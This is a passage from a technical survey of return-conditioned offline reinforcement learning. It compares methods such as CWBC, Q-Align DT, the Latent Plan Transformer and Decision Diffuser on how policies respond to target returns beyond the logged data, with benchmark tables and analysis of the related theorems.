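In the published paper, Ding and colleagues promise to release the source code "after the blind review process", but neither the paper's page in the conference proceedings nor its page at NVIDIA, where two of them worked, links to any code. The tables of settings omit the network sizes, so anyone repeating the experiments would have to guess them. No independent replication appears to have been published.

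Two later papers use similar ideas but do not test BR-RCRL, so they provide no evidence about its two networks or its threshold rule. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same Bayes formula to define the return-conditioned policy as the behaviour policy reweighted by a ratio of return densities. *CtRL-Sim* (2024), which controls simulated road users, predicts a distribution of returns for each one. It then shifts that distribution with the exponential factor from *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, so a developer can adjust each road user's behaviour.

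Yang and Zhang (2026) compare their model with ten other methods on the same nine locomotion datasets, but BR-RCRL is not among them. Their model averages 95.2, 12 points above BR-RCRL's 83.2, though it trains with a learned value function and BR-RCRL does not. Wang and colleagues (2026) take the returns out of the Decision Transformer's sequence, and their version averages 82.6 without a value function or a return model.

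## Training the policy to behave well at high targets

BR-RCRL avoids unsupported targets by selecting the target automatically. The user could still choose the target if training determined how the policy behaves at high targets, which ordinary training does not. Nguyen and colleagues train this behaviour with artificial labels, and Yang and Zhang train it with a penalty based on a learned value function. Both methods keep the target return as an ordinary input to the policy.

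### Drawing good episodes more often

Nguyen and colleagues call their method ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning, or CWBC ("behavioral cloning" is another name for imitation). Its first part changes how often training uses each episode. The program sorts the logged episodes by return into 20 bins of equal width. To pick a training example, it draws a bin $b$ with probability

$$P(b)\;\propto\;\frac{f(b)}{f(b)+\lambda}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\bar r_b-r^*|}{\kappa}\right)$$

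and then draws an episode from that bin at random. Here $f(b)$ is the bin's share of the episodes, $\bar r_b$ is its average return and $r^*$ is the best return in the dataset. The exponential factor favours high returns. Its scale $\kappa$ is the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile, so it adapts to each dataset. The fraction holds back bins with very few episodes, which would otherwise repeat too often.

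Suppose that 30% of the episodes are in a poor bin, $3\kappa$ below the best return, and 0.5% are in the top bin. With the published $\lambda$ of 0.01, the poor bin's weight is about 0.048 and the top bin's is about 0.333. The program therefore draws from the top bin about seven times as often as from the poor one, although the top bin holds only a sixtieth as many episodes. With $\lambda=0$, it would draw from the top bin about 20 times as often.

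Deleting the poor episodes would be simpler, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that it wastes data and makes training noisier. In their tests on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, RvS, the plain feedforward policy, averaged 64.6 when trained on all the episodes and 56.5 when trained on only the top tenth.

### Teaching a plateau

Weighting cannot create examples above the best logged return. The second part of CWBC, the *conservative term*, makes them up. For each episode above the 95th percentile of returns, the program draws a random number $\varepsilon$ and adds it to the return-to-go at every step. It then trains the policy to output the recorded action anyway:

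$$C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(r_\tau>r_{95})\;\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t\big(a_t-\pi_\theta(s_t,\,R_t+\varepsilon)\big)^2\right],$$

where $r_\tau$ is the episode's return and $|\tau|$ its length. (RvS then divides $R_t+\varepsilon$ by the number of steps remaining, as usual.) The range of $\varepsilon$ makes the episode's new label fall between $r^*$ and $r^*+3{,}464$. If the best return in the data is 4,000, an episode that earned 3,700 gets labels anywhere from 4,000 to 7,464. The ordinary training loss still uses the true label of 3,700 with the same actions.

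The policy is therefore trained on the same state and the same correct action with many different high targets. It learns a plateau, where raising the target beyond this point should not change the action. The new labels are false as a record of the log, since the episode never earned 7,464. They replace the undefined zero-divided-by-zero case with the designer's decision that the policy should act as in the best episodes when a request is too high.

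When Nguyen and colleagues applied the term to all episodes, or to the top half, the policy performed poorly on Walker2d medium-replay because it learned to respond to high targets with mediocre behaviour. Giving the term ten times its usual weight also hurt performance.

The plateau seems to extend beyond the artificial labels. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, the best episode earned about 4,980, so the labels stop near 8,450, below the expert's return of 12,135. Asking the policy for the expert's return still did not degrade its performance. Xu and colleagues' result on straight-line extrapolation suggests an explanation. If the network's output does not change with the target at the edge of the training range, extending it in a straight line keeps it constant.

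### Scores at the expert's return

Nguyen and colleagues used the expert's return as the target on every dataset, with no tuning. The table shows three of the datasets and the average over all nine.

| Training of RvS | HalfCheetah medium | HalfCheetah medium-replay | Walker2d medium-replay | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.2 | −0.4 | 54.0 | 64.6 |
| Weighting only | 4.0 | −0.8 | 61.2 | 61.7 |
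| Conservative term only | 40.7 | 36.8 | 62.0 | 73.1 |
| Both (CWBC) | 42.2 | 40.4 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| Top tenth of episodes | 1.4 | −0.1 | 47.1 | 56.5 |
| Top tenth and conservative term | 36.2 | 35.7 | 53.9 | 71.8 |

The conservative term produces most of the improvement. Weighting alone lowers the average because the policy still collapses at targets beyond the data. Once the conservative term prevents that collapse, weighting adds 3.4 points. The two HalfCheetah datasets in the table account for nearly two thirds of CWBC's total gain.

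CWBC's scores there, 42.2 and 40.4, are almost identical to those from imitating the top tenth of episodes without a target (42.5 and 40.6), as expected if its plateau is learned from the best episodes. CWBC does better than this imitation on the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, and its overall average is 2.5 points higher. None of CWBC's nine average scores exceeds that of the best logged episode.

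Decision Transformer was already fairly stable at high targets, and CWBC raised its average score from 66.7 to 71.9. More than 40% of that gain comes from Hopper medium-replay, where the score rose from 56.4 to 76.9. The 56.4 baseline was low and varied greatly between training runs, and both scores are below the 82.7 that Chen and colleagues originally reported.

A user could instead clip any target above the best return in the dataset to that return. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on Walker2d, where CWBC conditioned on the expert's return matched or beat RvS at its best clipped target on all three datasets. With CWBC, the user doesn't have to find out whether 0.8 or 1.0 times the maximum works better. But Walker2d is a mild test because its best logged episodes already score 90 or more. HalfCheetah would have been more informative, since the expert's return there is much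 further from the medium and medium-replay data.

Nguyen and colleagues also object that clipping rules out any return above the data, whereas CWBC only discourages departures from logged actions. In an appendix on Atari games, they report that CWBC achieved far higher returns than the best logged episode on Qbert and Seaquest, with the target set to five times the dataset's maximum. CWBC's normalised scores were 19.1 and 1.4, compared with −0.4 and 0.2 for ordinary RvS. But plain imitation, which has no target, scored 17.3 and 2.1. The logged returns and the test scores are also probably on different scales, as with Chen and colleagues' Seaquest result. The appendix is good evidence that CWBC prevents a collapse on these games, but weak evidence that it extrapolates. Nguyen and colleagues say in their conclusion that CWBC does not achieve the ideal of matching requests beyond the data.

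On AntMaze, where the return is either 0 or 1, the conservative term made no difference. Weighting raised the average success rate over six mazes from 18% to 29%.

### Penalising a worse action for a higher target

CWBC makes the policy act the same way at all very high targets. Yang and Zhang want a higher target to produce an action at least as good as a lower one does. Their method, Q-Align DT, gives a Decision Transformer a *critic*, a separate network that estimates each action's value $Q(s,a)$. The requirement is

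$$\frac{\partial}{\partial R}\,Q\big(s,\pi_\theta(s,R)\big)\;\ge\;0.$$

Computing this derivative at every training step would be slow, so Yang and Zhang compare two targets instead. For each stretch of logged data, they add one random number $\delta$ to all the returns-to-go and run the policy with and without the change. If $\hat a$ is the action for the original target and $\hat a^\delta$ the action for the changed one, the *alignment loss* at that step is

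$$L_{\text{align}}=\begin{cases}\big|Q(s,\hat a^\delta)-Q(s,\hat a)\big| & \text{if the critic ranks the two actions against the order of the targets,}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the policy's actions at targets of 3,000 and 4,000 have estimated values of 200 and 190. The loss $L_{\text{align}}$ is then 10, and training changes the action at 4,000 to one with a higher value. If that action had a value of 205, the loss would be zero. With a negative $\delta$, training instead changes an action that is too good for a low target to a worse one. The total loss is the usual error in predicting logged actions and states plus a multiple of $L_{\text{align}}$.

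The loss is zero once the order is right, so widening the gap does not reduce it further. Yang and Zhang tried a version that always rewarded a wider gap. The score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on Hopper medium and from 95.1 to 14.3 on Walker2d medium, probably because the policy moved towards actions that the critic overrated.

The random change $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 15,000 on HalfCheetah, which is larger than the expert's return, and 10,000 on Hopper, which is three times the expert's return. Training therefore covers targets far above any that a user would enter. CWBC's training does the same over a smaller range. When Yang and Zhang reduced the standard deviation to 500 on HalfCheetah medium, the score fell from 65.5 to 43.3, about the level of imitation.

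The alignment loss penalises returns that are in the wrong order, not returns that miss their targets. It is zero for a policy that earns 10, 20 and 30 when asked for 60, 80 and 100, and also for one that ignores its target. Within the range of the data, the imitation loss supplies the scale by tying each logged return to the actions that preceded it. Above that range, nothing in the training loss makes the achieved return equal the target.

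### Training the critic with raised targets

The critic can only lead the policy to better behaviour if it recognises such behaviour. Yang and Zhang first train it on the log and then continue to train it alongside the policy, with the learning target

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q'\big(s',\,\pi'(s',R'+\Delta)\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $R'$ is the logged return-to-go at the next state $s'$, and $Q'$ and $\pi'$ are slowly updated copies of the two networks. A positive $\Delta$ raises the target the policy gets at the next state. With $\Delta=0$, the critic estimates roughly what the behaviour policy would earn. With a large $\Delta$, it estimates what an agent would earn if it then acted as well as the current policy can. Better estimates improve the policy's actions at high targets, and those actions improve the estimates in turn. This process is dynamic programming, so it allows stitching.

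To measure how much this loop contributes, Yang and Zhang froze the critic after the initial training. On the medium datasets, the average score fell from 87.7 to 79.7, and the return-alignment error, the typical gap between requested and achieved scores across a range of targets, rose from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the extra error came from low targets, where the robot fell over within the first few steps. A frozen critic has learned mainly about mediocre behaviour, and they think it gives weak and noisy guidance on how to earn a small but steady return.

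### A theorem for ever larger targets

Yang and Zhang's Theorem 5.2 describes what happens as the target grows without limit while the critic stays fixed:

$$\lim_{R\to\infty}\pi_\theta(s,R)=\arg\max_{a}\,Q(s,a).$$

The policy ends up taking the action the critic rates highest. If this held in practice, an absurdly high request would work best.

The proof considers a target above every return in the log. No logged example has that target, so the imitation loss does not apply and only the ranking of actions remains. The proof assumes that the policy reproduces each logged action at that action's logged return. If a logged action had a higher value than the policy's choice at the extreme target, the ranking would be violated, so the loss is zero only if the policy's choice is at least as good as every logged action. That assumption also excludes a policy that ignores its target, because such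 a policy could not reproduce different logged actions in the same state.

The theorem's step from "as good as every logged action" to "the best action" assumes that the data contain every action in every state. No robot dataset comes close to this. HalfCheetah has six motors, so even ten settings per motor would give a million possible actions in each state, as many as there are steps in the whole medium dataset. Without full coverage, an action missing from the log also satisfies the condition if the critic overrates it.

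*Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a policy that simply maximises a learned critic.

| Dataset | Decision Transformer | Highest-value action |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah expert | 91.4 | −4.1 |
| Hopper expert | 110.1 | 1.8 |
| Walker2d expert | 109.2 | −0.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 36.6 | 52.8 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 82.7 | 92.1 |
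| Walker2d medium-replay | 66.6 | 91.2 |

Medium-replay data contain varied actions with varied results, so the critic learns to distinguish good actions from bad ones. In expert data, the actions taken in any given state are good and nearly identical, and a critic trained only on those tends to give every action nearly the same value. Small errors then determine which action it rates highest. Kim and colleagues reproduced the effect with a toy car on a line, where they could compute the true values. The critic was accurate when the logged actions varied by up to 0.5 around the best action, but gave every action almost the same value when they varied by only 0.05.

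On narrow data, the policy in the theorem's limit therefore fails completely. Q-Align DT may do better at finite targets, because the same network learns both to imitate and to rank, and imitation keeps its actions near the logged ones. Yang and Zhang's nine locomotion datasets don't test this, since none consists only of expert episodes.

A second theorem concerns the number of policies that respect the order. With four actions and five targets, there are $4^5=1{,}024$ ways to assign actions to targets in one state, but only 56 in which the value never falls as the target rises. Choosing among fewer candidates takes less data. The error bound, which comes from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, depends on the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so in this example it shrinks by only about 13%. The bound still guarantees nothing for a return that the data lack.

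### Scores and tracking compared

On the nine locomotion datasets, Q-Align DT's scores add up to 856.9, compared with 685.4 for Decision Transformer. These appear to be the best scores reached during training, because a separate table of end-of-training scores gives lower totals of 828.8 and 664.6. Q-Align DT's closest competitors also use critics.

- QT, from Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, scores 808.6. It subtracts a multiple of the critic's value from Decision Transformer's loss, so training pushes every action towards a higher value whatever the target. At run time it tries several targets and takes the action with the highest value.
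- QCS, the method in Kim and colleagues' paper, scores 812.3. It uses the critic more when learning from poor episodes and less when learning from good ones, where the critic is least reliable.

Yang and Zhang also measured return-alignment errors for these methods, for Decision ConvFormer and for Tanaka and colleagues' RADT.

| Dataset | Decision ConvFormer | RADT | Decision Transformer | QT | QCS | Q-Align DT |
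|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium-replay | 14.05 | 14.27 | 18.67 | 35.93 | 20.55 | 6.39 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 12.65 | 6.49 | 11.38 | 39.69 | 27.49 | 10.10 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 28.67 | 50.15 | 30.93 | 28.25 | 28.12 | 17.80 |
| Walker2d medium | 16.72 | 18.68 | 30.69 | 38.25 | 40.85 | 6.25 |
| Hopper medium | 16.03 | 14.99 | 16.08 | 31.42 | 32.19 | 8.39 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 28.89 | 25.23 | 29.22 | 28.07 | 28.88 | 12.36 |
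| Walker2d medium-expert | 13.62 | 10.15 | 18.88 | 63.71 | 48.37 | 6.84 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 12.22 | 8.18 | 16.92 | 21.39 | 24.91 | 11.70 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 17.88 | 17.55 | 19.79 | 21.24 | 43.95 | 1.24 |
| Mean | 17.86 | 18.58 | 21.39 | 34.22 | 32.81 | 9.01 |

QT gets much higher returns than Decision Transformer but tracks targets much worse. Its mean error of 34.22 is worse than the 28.9 a policy would get by scoring 50 whatever the target. On Walker2d medium-expert, its error of 63.71 is about what a policy would get by always scoring 107. QT's training loss explains both results, because it rewards high value even when the target is low. Hu and colleagues' own figures for Walker2d medium-replay show the same pattern. With a target of 1,000, which corresponds to a normalised score of 22, QT scored 51.0 even without the run-time search, while Decision Transformer scored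 32.4. None of this is a fault if the user only wants the highest return.

Q-Align DT has the lowest error on seven of the nine datasets, and RADT has the lowest on the other two. Part of the improvement comes from the model's convolution layer. Adding only that layer to Decision Transformer reduced the mean error from 21.39 to 19.27, whereas adding only the alignment loss reduced it to 12.76.

The figures for HalfCheetah medium also show that the policy followed requests beyond its data. The best logged episode there scores 45. A policy that never exceeded 45 would have an error of at least 23.5, even with perfect tracking of lower targets, because it would miss every target between 45 and 100. Q-Align DT's error is 12.36, close to the 12 expected if it tracked targets perfectly up to its top score of 65 and then plateaued. The same reasoning applies to HalfCheetah medium-replay. The extra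 return depended on a critic trained by dynamic programming, in a nearly deterministic simulator with a reward at every step. Without the alignment loss, the score on HalfCheetah medium was 42.8.

### Critics that match the requested amount

An earlier method, CGDT, uses the critic's values themselves, whereas the alignment loss uses only their order. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced CGDT in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They start from the same Bayes formula as Ding and colleagues and train a critic to predict the distribution of returns after an action, as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They keep the ordinary policy and penalise the gap $(R-\mu)/\sigma$ between its target $R$ and the predicted mean for its action. A lucky return misleads the policy less, because the critic averages over outcomes. But the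 targets in this penalty are the logged returns, so CGDT's training, unlike Q-Align DT's, includes no targets above those in the data. CGDT scores 741.4 on the nine datasets, and Yang and Zhang did not measure its alignment error.

The critic can also be used to check actions at run time, as Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*. Their method, Doctor, gives the policy many targets close to the request, collects the proposed actions and takes the one whose estimated value is nearest to the request. If three actions have estimated values of 180, 210 and 240, Doctor takes the second for a request of 200. For a request of 400 it takes the third, so an excessive target leads to the proposal with the highest estimated value. Pei and colleagues prove that the chosen action's true value differs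 from the request by at most the smallest such difference among the proposals plus twice the critic's largest error. Adding proposals can reduce that smallest difference but not the critic's error.

Pei and colleagues tested Doctor on Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay after deleting the highest-return episodes, so that the data lacked some of the targets. Doctor stayed closer to the requested returns than Decision Transformer did, including at targets near and above the best remaining return. In a separate test on the three medium datasets, removing the critic's check raised the mean absolute error from 16.2 to 26.2 on HalfCheetah, from 10.4 to 12.9 on Hopper and from 12.0 to 28.6 on Walker2d.

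### Asking for a running speed

In HalfCheetah, the return is mostly distance covered, so setting a target return is nearly the same as setting a target speed. Yang and Zhang used this to test their policy on a different task, HalfCheetah-vel, where the robot must run at a given speed between 0 and 3 and loses reward for any deviation. They trained on the ordinary HalfCheetah medium-expert data and changed only the target return.

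The paper calls this zero-shot transfer, but it involves some calibration in the new task. This meant trying 40 target returns around an initial guess for the slowest and the fastest speed, keeping the best ones and interpolating for the speeds in between. Q-Align DT's average return was −142.3 over 200 steps, a loss of about 0.7 per step. With the same calibration, Decision Transformer got −764.6 and QT got −824.6. A version of Decision Transformer trained on the speed task itself got −188.4, or −38.6 with short expert demonstrations to guide it. With five trial targets instead of 40, Q-Align DT still got −158.5.

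Yang and Zhang then asked for speeds from 4 to 10 over 1,000 steps. Q-Align DT had the best average, −1,638 against −2,218 for RADT. It led at speeds of 4, 5, 9 and 10, but at least one other method did better at 6, 7 and 8. At 7, for example, RADT scored −1,026 and Q-Align DT −1,442. These speeds are above the benchmark's range but within that of the training data, which include speeds above 10. The results therefore measure how well the policy responds to requests for returns within and between the two clusters in the data, and provide little evidence about returns that the data lack.

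### When luck sets the highest return

CWBC is meant to keep high targets from doing harm, and Q-Align DT is meant to make higher targets produce better actions. The difference shows in the gamble that disproved the improvement claim for adaptive inference. There, action A returns either 10 or 0 and action B always returns 5, so the best episodes in the log are those in which A returned 10. If CWBC's conservative term uses those episodes, it teaches the policy to take A at every target above 10. The policy's average return then stays at 3 however high the target, below the behaviour policy's 4.

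An accurate critic gives A a value of 3 and B a value of 5. The imitation loss in Q-Align DT favours A at a target of 10, because only A ever earned 10, and favours B at a target of 5. The higher target then leads to the worse action, which gives an alignment loss of 2. The two losses conflict here, although Yang and Zhang argue that they are compatible if the dataset is consistent. The relative weight of the losses determines which action the policy takes at 10. Above 10, the dataset has no examples to imitate, so only the alignment loss applies directly, and it favours B.

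That advantage depends on the critic getting the order right. On Hopper medium, the rank correlation between the critic's values and the returns actually earned was 0.94. It was only 0.26 on one of the small AntMaze datasets, where the only reward is for reaching the goal. Q-Align DT scored 73.2 on that dataset, against 83.7 for QT. CWBC needs no critic, so such errors cannot affect it.

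## Inferring a plan or guiding a diffusion model towards a high return

CWBC and Q-Align DT change how a policy picks its next action. Other methods model whole trajectories. Given a requested return, they first choose a plan, or a sequence of future states, that should achieve it. *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies Bayes' rule to such a plan, whereas BR-RCRL applies it to a single action.

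### A hidden plan in place of an action

The plan is a vector $z$ that appears nowhere in the log. The Latent Plan Transformer (LPT) has three parts:

- The *prior* says which plans are common. It draws a vector $z_0$ of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and a network $U$ turns this into the plan, $z=U(z_0)$.
- The *trajectory generator* $p(\tau\mid z)$ is a transformer that reads recent states and actions and uses the plan at every step. It has no return tokens.
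- The *return predictor* $p(y\mid z)$ is a small feedforward network. Its output $r(z)$ is the centre of a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, where $y$ is the return of the whole episode.

The model treats the trajectory and the return as independent given the plan $z$, so a requested return can affect the actions only through $z$.

Training has to fill in the missing plans. For each logged episode, the program starts from a random vector and improves it by *Langevin sampling*:

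$$z_0^{k+1}=z_0^k+s\,\nabla\log p(z_0^k\mid\tau,y)+\sqrt{2s}\,\epsilon^k,$$

where $s$ is a step size and $\epsilon^k$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient moves the vector towards plans that are common under the prior, that make the logged actions likely and that predict the logged return. The noise makes the result a random draw from the plausible plans instead of the single best one. The program then adjusts all three networks so that the episode becomes more likely under the plan it found. Kong and colleagues use 15 sampling steps, but this was slow for episodes of 1,000 steps. There they keep each episode's plan from the previous round of training and improve it with only two steps.

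The gradient adds up evidence from the whole episode, so a plan can summarise 1,000 steps even though the transformer processes at most 64 at a time. Training needs only the total return of each episode, not the reward for each step.

At run time, the user enters a return $y$ and the program samples a plan from

$$p(z_0\mid y)\;\propto\;p(z_0)\,p(y\mid z)^w .$$

With $w=1$ this is Bayes' rule. A larger *guidance weight* $w$ gives the requested return more influence relative to the prior. The plan then stays the same for the entire episode. There is no countdown, but the program also doesn't revise the plan if it stops making sense.

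### How far the prior restrains a request

For a Gaussian return predictor, the gradient that drives this search is

$$-z_0+\frac{w}{\sigma^2}\,\big(y-r(z)\big)\,\nabla r(z).$$

The first term pulls the plan back towards the centre of the prior, and the second pushes it towards the requested return. This push grows with the gap between the requested and predicted returns, so a very high target has much the same effect as a very high guidance weight.

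Suppose the plan is a single number, $U$ leaves it unchanged, the return predictor is $r(z)=50+10z$, and $\sigma=10$. The table shows the most likely plan for several requests.

| Requested return | $w$ | Most likely plan | Its predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.5 | 55 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.5 | 75 |
| 100 | 4 | 4.0 | 90 |
| 200 | 1 | 7.5 | 125 |
| 200 | 4 | 12.0 | 170 |

With $w=1$, the prior halves the distance between the request and the average return of 50. This makes moderate requests safer but sets no upper limit. A request for 200 leads to a plan 7.5 standard deviations from the centre, which no realistic log would contain, so the predicted return of 125 is pure extrapolation. The prediction would still be 125 if the true return levelled off at 90.

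BR-RCRL's action model has the same role as LPT's prior, since both favour what is familiar. But BR-RCRL's return model covers a fixed list of levels, and adaptive inference rejects any that are too unlikely from the current state. LPT's Gaussian instead gives every return some density under every plan, so the formula never becomes zero divided by zero, even for an unseen return. The answer for such a return is only as good as the return predictor is outside the data.

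### Mazes, robots and a board game

Kong and colleagues tested LPT on Maze2D, where an agent starts from a random position and earns 1 point whenever it is near a fixed goal. In the medium maze, the logged trajectories have an average return of 3.98 and a maximum of 47. Most are short, and few reach the goal. The table compares LPT with Decision Transformer and a variant of Decision Transformer that replaces logged returns-to-go with learned values.

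| Maze | Decision Transformer | With learned values | LPT | LPT, $w>1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31.0 | 57.3 | 65.4 | 70.6 |
| Medium | 8.2 | 13.3 | 20.6 | 26.7 |
| Large | 2.3 | 31.0 | 37.2 | 45.9 |

LPT clearly does better than Decision Transformer here, and the extra guidance helps in every maze. The paper doesn't state whether the scores are raw or normalised returns, so we can't tell from them how LPT compares with the best logged trajectory. It also doesn't list the target returns or report results for a range of them.

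To see how unusual the inferred plans were, Kong and colleagues plotted them with the training plans for the medium maze. Before the transformation $U$, the vectors inferred from the requested return lay far from the training population. After it, some plans were mixed in with the training plans and the rest lay in gaps between them. They conclude that the model can infer what to do even when the requested return is unlikely under the data.

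The plot supports a more modest reading, that $U$ helps by making an extreme request resemble those in the training data. If the transformed plans are close to training plans, the trajectory generator gets inputs it can handle, which should prevent a collapse. But the return predictor takes the same transformed plan as input, so the returns it predicts are probably also close to those in the data. The plot is also weak evidence that a plan lies "between" others, because it is a two-dimensional projection that preserves neighbours better than distances.

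The transformation $U$ matters for performance. Without it, LPT was only 2 to 5 points ahead of Decision Transformer on the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. On Walker2d, removing $U$ lowered LPT's score from 72.3 to 56.9, and replacing it with each of four smaller versions gave scores between 64.1 and 70.5.

When both methods were given only each episode's total return, LPT averaged 62.3 on the medium and medium-replay data for the three robots, or 65.8 with $w>1$, and Decision Transformer averaged 50.8. None of LPT's six scores exceeds the best logged episode in its dataset. The clearest sign of stitching is LPT's score of 61.9 on a kitchen task whose "mixed" dataset contains no complete solution, where Decision Transformer scored 17.2. LPT did badly on the large AntMaze. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the data, because three quarters of the logged trajectories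 in one of the maze's datasets are a single step long.

LPT also did well in one game with a random element, Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent. With a win counted as 1, it averaged 0.99, compared with 0.80 for Decision Transformer. Paster and colleagues' method, designed for settings with randomness, also scored 0.99. LPT still has no general protection against luck, however. Training infers each plan partly from the return, so a plan can encode that the episode was lucky, and a request for a high return would then select that plan.

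### Raising the target in small steps

A related group of researchers has used the same three-part model to design molecules, with a molecule in place of the trajectory and a chemical property in place of the return. The properties that chemists want usually lie far outside the available data. Kong, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Molecule Design by Latent Space Energy-Based Modeling and Gradual Distribution Shifting*, write that sampling directly at such a value does not work well, because it extrapolates the learned distribution. They approach it gradually instead:

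1. Take the best molecules so far and raise each one's property value by a small amount.
2. Infer a hidden vector for each raised value and generate a molecule from it.
3. Compute the new molecule's actual value with chemistry software.
4. Keep the best old and new molecules, with their actual values, and retrain the model on them.
5. Repeat.

Each request is only slightly beyond the model's current data, and the retraining turns successful extrapolations into data for the next round.

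They tested the steps separately on molecules that should bind to a human protein. The measure is the dissociation constant, in nanomoles per litre, where a lower value means tighter binding. The figures below are averages over the 100 best molecules after 30 rounds.

| Version | Dissociation constant |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.59 |
| Requesting the final value from the start | 137 |
| No property model, only selecting and retraining | 103 |

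Requesting the final value immediately was more than 200 times worse than approaching it in steps, and slightly worse than retraining on the best molecules without any request. The version with the immediate request was still improving over the last three rounds (from 211 to 166 to 137), so it apparently retrained as well. The size of the request is therefore the likely cause of the difference.

*Molecule Design by Latent Prompt Transformer* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the older components with a transformer and a learned transformation like LPT's. It states that inference from a property value is reliable only if the data support that value, and otherwise sets the target a small increment above the current best. On a different protein, the full method reached 0.08 and a single-round version reached 41.55. This comparison is less controlled, because the full method could also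 check up to 62,500 molecules with the software, 2,500 per round. Without any target, the same method reached only 403, so the requests contributed.

These experiments are the best evidence that asking a model for results beyond its data can produce them, but they depend on step 3. Schmidhuber's original agent had the same advantage. With only a fixed log, training on unchecked extrapolations would reinforce the model's mistakes. The software's values are also estimates and may differ from laboratory measurements.

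### Guiding a diffusion model

A *diffusion model* is trained to predict the random noise that has been added to real examples, such as pictures or sequences of states that a robot passes through. It generates a new example by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step.

*Guidance* steers these steps towards a requested property. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance*, describe the two usual forms. *Classifier guidance* trains a second network to recognise the property in noisy examples, and each step then also moves in the direction that makes the property more likely. This is Bayes' rule again, written with gradients:

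$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x).$$

The second network is hard to train because a heavily noised example contains little information about the property. *Classifier-free guidance* avoids the need for this network by training one network both with and without the label, as Frans and colleagues do with their advantage labels.

*Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) uses the classifier-free form in Decision Diffuser. The model generates a sequence of future states from a return and the recent states. A separate network, the *inverse dynamics model*, predicts the action that leads from the current state to the first planned one. The agent takes that action, observes the result and plans again. Ajay and colleagues leave actions out of the diffusion model because motor commands change abruptly and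 are hard to predict.

At each step, the program combines the network's prediction given the return with its prediction without the return, using Frans and colleagues' formula with a *guidance scale* $\omega$ in place of $w$. The returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the program always requests 1. Ajay and colleagues use guidance and reduce the randomness in each step because the dataset's mediocre trajectories would otherwise contaminate the plans.

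They also write that Decision Diffuser avoids the risk of distribution shift because it learns by maximum likelihood. That claim is too strong, because this training doesn't determine what the model plans when it is given a return that never followed the current state in the data. If the diffusion model then plans an impossible movement, the inverse dynamics model still outputs an action for it.

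Planning a sequence of states creates another problem when outcomes are random. Kong and colleagues warn that a model of how the environment responds should not depend on the requested return, because a request can't change the environment. Decision Diffuser's predicted states do depend on it. In the gamble where action A pays 10 with probability 0.3 and B always pays 5, a model asked for 10 would plan to take A and win.

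### How the error grows with the target

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, analyse how a diffusion model behaves as the target reward rises. In their setting, each example is a vector of $D$ numbers, but all real examples lie in a flat subspace with $d$ dimensions. Within the subspace, the reward is a linear function of the example, and moving off the subspace lowers the reward. They train a reward model on a small labelled dataset, then use it to label a much larger dataset for training the diffusion model.

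They measure regret, the target $a$ minus the average true reward of the generated examples, and prove that it is at most the sum of three errors:

| Error | Cause | Growth with the target $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward estimation | The reward model learned from limited labels | Roughly constant for small $a$, then in proportion to $a$ |
| On-support | The diffusion model is inaccurate within the subspace | In proportion to $a$ while $a<d$, then to $a^2$ |
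| Off-support | Generated examples leave the subspace | The bound on their distance from it eventually grows in proportion to $a$, and the cost depends on the penalty |

With $d=16$, raising the target from 4 to 8 doubles the bound on the on-support error, while raising it from 32 to 64 quadruples it. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many unlabelled examples.

The error's change from linear to quadratic growth matters because the guaranteed reward is the target minus the error. If the error is 20% of the target, a higher target raises the guarantee. If the error is $0.01a^2$, where $a$ is the target, the guarantee peaks at 25 for a target of 50 and falls to zero for a target of 100.

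The point where $a=d$ is not a useful estimate of where a real model fails. In this theory, rewards in the data average zero with a standard deviation of at most 1, so a target of 16 is at least 16 standard deviations above the average. The linear reward also makes extrapolation unusually easy, because moving in the same direction raises the reward everywhere. Yuan and colleagues extend the analysis to neural networks, but give no explicit formula for how the error grows. Fu and colleagues add in their paper on guidance that the analysis does not cover classifier-free guidance, which Decision Diffuser uses.

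In a simulation with $d=16$ and $D=64$, the average reward at first rose almost in line with the target, then fell as the examples moved further off the subspace. Yuan and colleagues saw a related effect when they steered the image generator Stable Diffusion with a reward that happened to favour colourful scenes. Higher targets raised the reward that their learned model predicted, but widened the gap between the predicted and true rewards. The pictures became more vivid and then visibly worse. This experiment used classifier guidance, in which a higher target strengthens the guidance at every step, as in LPT.

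### A sweep on Hopper

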